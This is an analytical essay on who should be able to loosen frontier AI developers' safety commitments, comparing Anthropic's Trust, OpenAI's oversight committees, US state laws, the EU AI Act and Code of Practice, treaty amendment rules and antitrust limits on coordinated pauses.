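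Any provision for bypassing the trustees would therefore probably be in the agreement that created the Trust. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majorities would rise as the Trust gained power, but it did not give the figures. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) records that Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its registration in October 2026. Neither the cover of the registration nor the press accounts of the share structure state the majority needed to amend or dissolve the Trust. Libnanews reports only that the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment.

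Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. The registration's cover is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it, because it gives employees a vote on "certain limited matters" without listing them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, describes the employees' stock as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. This is also consistent with his conclusion, but it doesn't show that the Trust is among those issues.

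Mowshowitz says those employees receive Class E stock almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and that the class expires when the founders' share does. According to Rijo, an employee who leaves for a competitor loses the stock. If these accounts are right, the people who could help the founders overrule the trustees would mostly be committed donors who still work for the company or at least have not joined a rival. They might well care about safety, but they would be poor substitutes for independent trustees because many of them would work for the managers whose decision was in dispute.

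### OpenAI's committees and its undertakings to two states

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and considers proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision. The group is useful for raising technical objections with management, but its members work for the chief executive, whom they advise.

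The Safety and Security Committee is closer to a guardian body. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. Its position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged this change in court. OpenAI gave them a series of undertakings, and they did not oppose the restructuring.

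According to the Delaware attorney general's statement at the time, the Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who must balance the two. The committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

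The undertakings also address the committee's independence. Its chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not the business's, though the chair may attend the business's board meetings as an observer. The Foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the chair, did not also sit on the business's board. That minimum is small, and the other directors may serve on both boards, in which case they would be supervising themselves.

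OpenAI does not need the attorneys general's approval to change its safety framework. It promised to give them advance notice of significant changes to its governance, which would let them object or go to court before a change took effect. They can also hold OpenAI to its undertakings, which, unlike the framework, it cannot rewrite on its own.

| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| New text for the safety framework | Board approves after consulting the Trust | Management decides on the advisory group's recommendation; the Foundation's committee may review |
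| Going ahead because rivals are equally dangerous | Board and Trust both approve the Risk Report | Management decides; the committee may halt a release |
| Choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Trust approves | No comparable rule |
| Transfer of a sufficiently capable model | Advance notice to the Trust, under the charter of early October | No comparable rule |
| Significant change of governance | Trust's consent needed to convert its share, under the same charter | Advance notice to the attorneys general |

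### A chief executive who wants to drop a safeguard

Suppose both companies use classifiers to block help with biological weapons. The classifiers also block many legitimate biologists, who are moving to a competitor, and the chief executive wants to switch the classifiers off.

At Anthropic, the process depends on where the company promised the classifiers. If the policy itself requires them, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose an amendment, and the board consults the Trust. The board can adopt the amendment even if the trustees object, provided that Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. With all seven seats filled, the four directors whom the Trust elected could defeat the amendment if they voted together. With one of those seats empty, as in early October, the board could split three to three, and the chief executive could break the tie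 in favor of his own proposal unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could respond by removing directors who voted for the amendment, but the classifiers might already be off by then.

If the classifiers appear only in a Risk Report, Anthropic can depart from the report without amending the policy, as long as it tracks and discloses noteworthy changes. Nobody outside management necessarily has to agree beforehand. The trustees could ask for an outside review of the report, but Anthropic needs their approval only if its justification is largely that its competitors are just as dangerous. A chief executive who argued instead that the classifiers did little good would not need that approval.

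OpenAI's chief executive would take the proposal to the Safety Advisory Group, hear its recommendation and decide. The Foundation's committee could then order the company to keep the classifiers, or halt the release of the next model until it did. The company would not have to tell the attorneys general, because switching off a classifier does not change its governance. They might still step in if they learned that directors had put revenue ahead of the mission on a safety question.

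The committee at OpenAI can therefore stop this decision more directly than the Trust can, but it has to notice the problem and act, or the classifiers will be turned off. Anthropic's board must vote before the policy changes, which protects the written rule better but leaves management more freedom over anything the policy doesn't mention. Neither company requires a financially disinterested body to consent to every change that weakens a safeguard, so neither has fully adopted what supporters of this view want.

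### Objections and replies

A guardian that a company only has to consult cannot block a change. Anthropic's trustees, for example, had no separate vote on the February rewrite that removed the pause pledge. The board approved it unanimously, and Kreps held one of the Trust's seats until May, so at least one director whom the trustees had chosen voted for it. He may have thought the rewrite was right, but choosing directors does not guarantee that they will defend an old commitment.

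Supporters can reply that Anthropic could easily fix this by changing "in consultation with" to "with the consent of" in its rule for amendments, and placing the rule in its charter, where the board could not delete it alone. But trustees with that power could also block sensible corrections, such as the longer interval between evaluations that Anthropic adopted in 2024. Requiring their consent only for changes that loosen a commitment would help, as long as management does not decide which changes those are. In April 2026 Anthropic ruled out a reading of its AI research threshold under which doubling researchers' productivity would have been enough to meet it. Anthropic said that this did not significantly change the policy, but a trustee who had read the threshold the broader way might have called it a loosening.

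Another objection is that the guardian's own charter can be amended. This is partly unfair, because any permanent body needs some procedure for correcting a bad design, and trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise entrench themselves. The trustees are already somewhat accountable. Anthropic has said that the company, and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, can enforce the trust agreement. Who can amend the agreement matters more. Public investors have little chance of removing Anthropic's Trust against the founders' wishes, so the Trust should protect fairly well against outside pressure for profit. If founders and employees can overrule it together, it protects much less well against the company's own managers, who are the people most likely to propose dropping a safeguard.

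The trustees may also lack technical expertise. Anthropic says they should know about AI safety, among other subjects, but those named above come from global health, economics, national security and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees who can't evaluate a model themselves may end up relying on the staff whose conclusions they are supposed to check. Their power to request reviews and approve the reviewers partly addresses this, since an economist can hire someone who understands classifiers. An economist can also ask whether the company declared a safeguard unnecessary only when it became expensive. OpenAI's committee had more technical leadership when the company gave its undertakings, since its chair, Zico Kolter, was a professor of machine learning.

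Guardians may also face too much opposition to use their strongest powers effectively. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose directors had no duty to increase profits, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried clients and investors that the same thing could not happen there.

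Anthropic's trustees have not had to test that claim in public by removing directors over a safety dispute. If they tried, staff and investors might put similar pressure on them, whatever the charter allowed. This is a reason to give a guardian smaller powers as well as large ones. Refusing a single amendment would anger some people, but it would be much less likely to set off a mass resignation than dismissing the chief executive, and trustees would probably be more willing to refuse.

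## The view that public authorities should hold the power of revision

Supporters of public control argue that a company's trustees, even those who own no shares in it, are the wrong people to approve a weaker safeguard because the public did not choose them. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims will have had no stake in the developer and no say in its decisions, so the people who accept that risk should at least answer to them. Legislators answer to the public through elections, regulators answer to legislators, and courts can overturn regulators' unlawful decisions.

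Daniel Didech, who sponsored an AI safety law in the Illinois House, argued from history. The Daily Herald quotes him as saying that governments responded to cars, electricity and air travel "by building safeguards, so everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe". California's legislature gave a narrower reason when it passed its own law, SB 53, in 2025. It found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

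The argument from exposure is weaker across borders. A pathogen released in Chicago could kill people in Lagos, who have no vote in Illinois. Even so, a legislature represents far more of the people at risk than a company's board does, and it can bind every developer that operates in its territory.

Public authorities can use this power in two ways. They can let the developer write and revise its own framework but regulate the process, as three American states do. Or they can set the rule themselves, so the developer has nothing to revise. The European Union does some of each.

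### Laws that regulate how developers revise

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a framework and comply with it. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer revisits and updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update. The developer must therefore disclose its process for changing the framework, but it can choose almost any process. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a "material modification", publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

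The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. The developer therefore makes the first judgment about whether an edit counts. An edit like Anthropic's 2025 "minor revision" on insider threats could be disputed under this standard. The law's 30-day deadline is also looser than Anthropic's own rule, which requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

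SB 53 goes beyond transparency by penalizing a developer that breaches its own framework. A promise in the framework is therefore a legal duty until the developer removes it. The penalty also applies to late publication and to materially misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made those statements reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. It is small, at most $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the framework rules cover.

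Penalizing broken promises also gives developers a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, says Anthropic's separate compliance document is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defends the separate document as necessary for flexibility. It may be necessary, but it lets Anthropic choose which of its promises the attorney general can enforce.

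New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 copy most of this design. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes all three laws as using the same core template. The New York and Illinois laws repeat the annual review, the 30-day deadline and the undefined term "material modification", but raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

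The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the law and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. From January 2027, a large developer will also need a current disclosure statement on file with the office before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the office does not assess the model's safety before accepting the statement.

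The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the version before final passage, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material deviations and the reasons for them. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The law firm Akerman compares the law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves investors to judge them. Akerman reads the law as giving Illinois no power to decide which models are good or bad.

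The EU asks for more through its voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act in some other way.

Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory must assess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework or its own adherence to it has been materially undermined. A serious incident at another company can provide such grounds if the models are similar. In the assessment, the signatory considers whether its measures suit the risks it expects over the next year and lists any failures to follow the framework,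 with the reasons. If it expects further failures, it must write a plan to prevent them.

Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. The signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, unredacted access within five business days of confirming the update. The framework must also remain "at least state-of-the-art". California has no such minimum standard, so a developer there may publish a bad framework as long as it covers the required topics.

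Even so, Zhu (2026) argues in *Silent Revision* that neither California nor the EU requires developers to list every commitment they change. A developer could write two pages on why it modernized its testing without mentioning that it had dropped four tests. Zhu studied successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that the developers' own accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify most material changes. He also found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions of its compliance framework from the portal that hosts it, so readers cannot check Anthropic's description of the changes against the old texts.

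### What happens when a developer deletes a test

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that before every major release it will run a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. The trials are slow and expensive. On 1 March 2028, when all three state laws will apply in full on their current timetable, the board deletes the promise and plans to release a new model in April without a trial.

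| Law | What the developer must do | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish the new framework and a justification by 31 March | The attorney general, if the developer publishes late, misleads the public or broke the old promise before deleting it |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, and send the framework to the state office if the office has made a rule requiring it | The attorney general, on the same grounds |
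| Illinois' SB 315 | The same, and give the next annual auditor access to the relevant documents | The attorney general, on the same grounds; the auditor can report a violation but not punish it |
| EU Code of Practice, if the developer has signed it | Add a changelog entry and give the AI Office the unredacted text by 8 March | The Commission, if the remaining tests no longer satisfy the AI Act |

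None of these laws requires the developer to get permission first. In the three states, liability depends more on the order of events than on the deletion. A developer that releases the model in February without the trial and deletes the promise in March has violated its framework and may have to pay a penalty. If it instead deletes the promise in March and releases the model in April, still without the trial, it has followed the law as long as its remaining framework covers the required topics, although the model's safety may be the same in both cases.

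The statutes also do not settle which version of the framework applies between a change and its publication. If the developer released the model on 10 March, before publishing the new text, an attorney general could argue that the old framework was still the one the public had been given. The developer could reply that the law allows 30 days to publish a change it has already made.

Private citizens cannot sue to restore the test. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, and that California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general. California does let employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. The missing test would probably become public, because the developer must summarize its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators when it releases the model. Customers, journalists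 and legislators could then complain.

The Commission has a better chance of reversing the decision. The Code requires signatories to evaluate their models and to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and deleting one test from the framework does not remove that duty. The developer has probably complied if other methods measure the same risk just as well, but if they don't, the AI Office can object that the framework is no longer state of the art. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). However, it can use these powers only after the deletion, and only if the AI Office notices the problem and is willing to act.

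So even the EU's version leaves the developer in charge of the text of its own commitments. For people who want the public to decide when a protection is loosened, these laws are a partial success. They make it easier to see when a developer weakens its commitments, and they penalize breaking them, but the developer can usually withdraw a commitment before breaking it.

### Rules that the authority sets itself

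The AI Act also contains rules that developers cannot change. It presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

Article 51 of the Act lets the Commission change this number, 10^25 operations, by delegated act, a measure that amends or supplements limited parts of a law with the EU legislature's permission. The drafters expected the number to go out of date. Better algorithms might let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing, which would be a reason to lower the number. If models trained with 10^25 operations came to seem harmless, the Commission might raise it.

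Suppose the Commission wanted to raise the threshold to 10^26. Under Article 97, it would consult experts chosen by the member states, adopt the change, and notify the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Each would then have three months to object, and either could extend the period by another three. Either could block the change alone, Parliament by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified majority, which takes account of both the number of countries and their populations. If neither objected in time, the new threshold would become law.

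A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would then fall below the threshold. Its developer would no longer have the extra duties unless the Commission designated that model as a systemic risk. The developer could lobby for this change but could not make it by editing its own framework.

Parliament and the Council can only veto the Commission's changes, not amend them, so a change can pass if neither body acts. The Commission's power lasts for five years at a time, and either body can revoke it or oppose its renewal. The Commission cannot use this power to abolish the duty to evaluate models, because that would require new legislation.

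California chose a more cautious arrangement for its threshold. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. New York's office will also recommend amendments. In both states, only elected legislators can make the changes, which is better for accountability but makes it easier for an outdated threshold to stay in force.

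The Code of Practice falls between the two designs because independent experts wrote it but public authorities supervise it. When it came out, a commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu urged the Commission to set up a procedure for updating it, with reviews about every two years and emergency changes in very rare cases. Such a procedure would let a public authority raise the minimum standard for every signatory without waiting for each company to revise its framework.

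### Governments loosen protections too

A developer that cannot delete a rule itself may still persuade a government to delete it. Critics of public control point out that governments want investment, tax revenue and military power, and that they face some of the same competitive pressure as companies. Several recent cases support this criticism.

New York weakened the RAISE Act within months of passing it. It cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also moved the start date from March 2026 to January 2027. The state made these changes mostly to be consistent with California, which simplifies compliance for companies that operate in both states. New York kept some stricter rules, such as requiring developers to report a critical safety incident within 72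 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

In a larger example, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of medical devices. The original deadlines were August 2026 for most of these systems and August 2027 for those built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

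The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready, and that simpler rules would help European firms compete. Civil society groups replied that the delay left people without protections the EU had already promised. Both points have some merit, since a company cannot easily follow a standard that doesn't exist yet, but the EU could have postponed only the duties that depended on one. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline, which ended the dispute for now. They also added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery.

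The Omnibus is weaker evidence about frontier models than critics sometimes suggest. The postponed duties mostly concern how people use AI in sensitive settings, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule. The procedure was also very different from a company's. The Commission published its proposal, and Parliament and the Council had to agree to it, whereas Anthropic announced the removal of its pause pledge on the day the change took effect. The Omnibus largely met the test set by supporters of public control, which is that people should be able to see a proposed change, object to it and vote against those responsible. They never claimed that governments would always keep a protection.

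### The dispute over federal pre-emption

In the United States, the argument is largely about which public authority should decide. Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), warned that the laws in New York and California might conflict with this policy.

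Supporters of a national standard argue that developers sell the same model across the country and should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. State officials answer that they are filling a gap in federal law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, justified SB 53 partly by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The states have so far copied one another closely, so the burden of conflicting rules is fairly small, though it might grow if more states added their own requirements.

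An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and this one did not deter New York or Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted, and the final version followed in March. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. A federal statute would be a more serious threat. California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could cancel SB 53's penalties for broken promises without the state's consent.

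Anthropic became involved when a draft federal bill it had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on another federal proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not convinced it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin acknowledged that the draft contained good provisions, but objected that some of its language seemed intended to prevent states from blocking dangerous deployments. He also thought it set an extremely high bar for the federal government to block one.

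Amodei accepted in October that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. But he rejected the broader charge that the company puts its commercial interests first. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. The draft had not become law by late October.

Whether states could add stricter rules would depend on whether a federal law sets a floor, which would let them, or a ceiling, which would forbid it. To avoid duplication, Illinois's engrossed bill lets developers comply by following a designated federal standard, but only if that standard's requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are substantially equivalent or stricter. Under a ceiling, a state could not respond to a new danger even if Congress took years to do so. State legislators are not entirely consistent on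 this point, since California and Illinois both prevent their own cities from regulating frontier developers' safety practices.

### The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic relax its limits

In early 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to loosen its bans on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses.

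Its officials argued that Congress, the courts and military commanders already decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. This is close to the main argument for public control, that an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself. Amodei treated lawfulness as too weak a safeguard in his public reply on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up with this.

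Anthropic refused to give way. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the government had acted lawfully.

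The dispute is the hardest of these cases for supporters of public control, because the government wanted less protection and the developer wanted more. They can reply that the Pentagon acted as a customer, not a legislature. It made its demand in contract negotiations, and the people mass surveillance would affect had no vote on the terms. If Congress had debated the two limits and passed a law on them, that law would have had much more authority, whichever side won.

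That reply is reasonable, but it narrows the view a lot. Supporters would have to explain which public bodies may loosen a commitment and by what procedure, since "the government" includes a defense department with strong reasons to want fewer limits. They could also insist that public rules set only a minimum, so that a developer would need public permission to do less than the rules require but would be free to do more. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, but it could not punish a company for being stricter than the law.

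The existing state laws would not have helped Anthropic much. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, and its definition of that risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a future contract required a developer to drop a safeguard promised in its framework, California might be unable to penalize the developer for complying.

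## The view that the parties should revise only together

A government can bind developers in its own territory but has little power over their rivals abroad, and a company has no authority over its competitors. So companies and countries that want to limit one another have to bargain. Supporters of joint revision argue that a commitment made in such a bargain belongs to all the parties, so none of them should loosen its own part without the others' agreement.

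Suppose three developers each promise to give outside testers sixty days with every new model before release. Each gives up two months of sales because the other two do the same. If one of them then cuts its wait to thirty days, it can start selling a month earlier than rivals that still wait sixty. Even if it published the new text with an honest explanation, as California's law and the Seoul commitments require, the other two would still have lost the equal delay that made them willing to wait.

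The argument only covers promises that the parties exchanged. Anthropic's old pause pledge was one-sided, so its competitors had no claim to be consulted when the company dropped it, though its employees and customers may have had one. In 2026 Anthropic made a conditional offer. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers did too and it could check that they had. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better if they cooperated, but each gains by defecting. If rivals accepted Anthropic's offer, a rule of joint revision would stop any of them from defecting simply by editing its promise, but it would not stop them from cheating in secret.

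### What treaty law does by default

States have bargained like this for centuries, and the Vienna Convention supplies amendment rules for treaties that have none of their own. Article 39, reproduced in *Session 11 VCLT Articles 39. and 40*, provides that a treaty "may be amended by agreement between the parties". Under this default, either party to a two-party treaty can veto an amendment. The commentary *Article 39 General rule regarding the amendment of treaties* explains that the article matters mainly for treaties between two states and as a fallback, because states can agree on their own procedure.

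Article 40 covers treaties with more than two parties. Every party must be told of a proposed amendment and may take part in negotiating it, but the amendment binds only the parties that accept it, on the principle that a state owes other states only what it has consented to. The old text continues to govern dealings between a state that refuses the amendment and the other parties.

Under Article 41, some of the parties can change a treaty among themselves. Another commentary, *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties*, calls this "modification" to distinguish it from an amendment, which is meant for all the parties. It warns that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. If the treaty doesn't mention such side agreements, they are lawful only if they don't change the other parties' rights or burdens or undermine the treaty's purpose.

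Three states might promise one another by treaty not to allow any training run above 10^26 operations. If two of them later want to raise the limit to 10^27 and the third refuses, the two can adopt the amendment, but each still owes the third state the old limit, and allowing any run above 10^26 would breach that obligation. The refusal therefore blocks the change in practice. If the two wanted a stricter limit of 10^25, they could agree on it without the third state, which would lose nothing. For a limit like this one, the default rules already make loosening harder than tightening.

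Other promises are easier to split up. If the three states had agreed to send one another reports of AI incidents, two of them could stop sending reports to each other but keep sending them to the third.

### The vetoes in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article VIII of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, sets out how the treaty can be amended. Any party may propose an amendment, and the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia circulate it. If a third of the parties ask for a conference, those three governments must convene one. The amendment then needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that sat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the day the three governments circulated the proposal.

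The same states must ratify the amendment, along with a majority of all the parties, before it takes effect. Even then it binds only the parties that have ratified it.

The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Each can block an amendment by voting against it or by never ratifying it. The agency's board has 35 members, so a few dozen governments may hold a veto at any one time, but only the five are sure to keep theirs. Countries that want firmer duties to disarm therefore need the consent of the governments that would have to disarm. The parties have never amended the treaty.

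The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water combines a veto with majority rule. According to the text in UK Parliament's *HC Deb 25 July 1963 vol 681 c1961* (1963), an amendment needs a majority that includes all the original parties (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union). Once that majority has ratified it, it binds all parties, including those that voted against it. In 1991 the parties held a conference on an amendment to extend the ban to underground tests. The United States opposed the amendment, and it failed.

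An AI treaty on either pattern would probably give vetoes to the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers.

### The arithmetic of consent

Each additional veto makes a change less likely to pass. Suppose each party accepts a proposal with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* parties then accept with probability *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.95, the chance of unanimity is about 90% with two parties, 44% with sixteen (the number of companies that the UK government first listed as signing the Seoul commitments), and 21% with thirty.

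Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs the acceptance of twenty of the thirty parties, so it fails only if at least eleven refuse. At a 95% acceptance rate, one or two refusals are typical, and eleven or more would occur about once in nine million proposals.

| Chance that each party accepts | Both of two accept | All thirty accept | At least twenty of thirty accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 21% | Over 99.99% |
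| 80% | 64% | 0.1% | 97% |
| 60% | 36% | Almost 0% | 29% |
| 50% | 25% | Almost 0% | 5% |

The two-thirds rule still stops most changes that divide the parties evenly, but requiring all thirty parties to agree stops most changes of any kind. For 90% of proposals to pass unanimously, each party would have to accept about 99.65% of them.

Real governments and companies do not decide independently. If all thirty rely on the same test results, they will tend to accept or refuse together, and in the extreme case all thirty accept 95% of proposals. If most proposals take from some parties what they give to others, every proposal may draw an objection from at least one party. The chance of unanimity would then be zero, even though each party still accepts 95% of proposals.

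The calculation also leaves out bargaining. A government that knows its vote is indispensable may refuse a change it likes until it gets a concession on trade. Proposers can respond by rewriting the text to suit the holdouts, so the probability of acceptance depends partly on the voting rule. The formula also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change, so it gives an urgent correction the same 21% chance as a reckless loosening.

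### What AI developers have agreed together

Employees of the leading developers asked for something like a joint arrangement in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that more than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI progress.

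Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and were not yet asking anyone to slow down. The letter commits no company to anything, so it needs no rule for amending or leaving it.

In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed a three-step plan. In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries would set common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. This step is still a proposal, so no company is bound by it. The first step is Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators, which the company made alone and can revise without asking anyone else.

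Amodei thinks the most effective method would be to regulate all US frontier developers, rather than rely on a pact among companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes his explanation that such regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He later proposed speed limits meant to keep AI systems from taking over the whole task of building their successors. If Congress enacted these limits, it could also revise them.

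Any company pact would need some rule for changing it. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". If the parties agree in advance on what lifts a pause, none of them can end it early by declaring that the danger has passed. Alaga and Schuett's earlier *Coordinated Pausing* includes such a condition. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and others working on similar models stop, and they resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

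President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight.

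The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces much of the accord's text. The extracts include no procedure for amending the four promises or leaving the accord. They show that the companies will meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, but don't specify how many must agree to an update. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore satisfy the accord with very different audits.

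The case for joint revision is fairly weak here, because the companies made similar promises about their own conduct, and not obviously in exchange for each other's. If Meta dismissed its outside auditor, the public would lose a protection, but Google would lose little that it had bargained for. Outside enforcement may matter more. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against businesses that deceive the public, might punish a company for breaking its published promises. A company that announced its departure beforehand would probably be harder to punish than one that kept claiming to comply.

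### Why competitors may be unable to agree on pace

American antitrust law could make an actual agreement about the pace of AI development illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead argues that a joint pause may look like one, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

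A court that did weigh benefits and harms might still refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of losing. Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials do not.

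Requiring the parties to revise their commitments only together would increase the legal risk. A plaintiff trying to prove an unlawful agreement would use as evidence the same features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for defection. A clause forbidding Anthropic to shorten its testing period without OpenAI's vote would be especially useful evidence.

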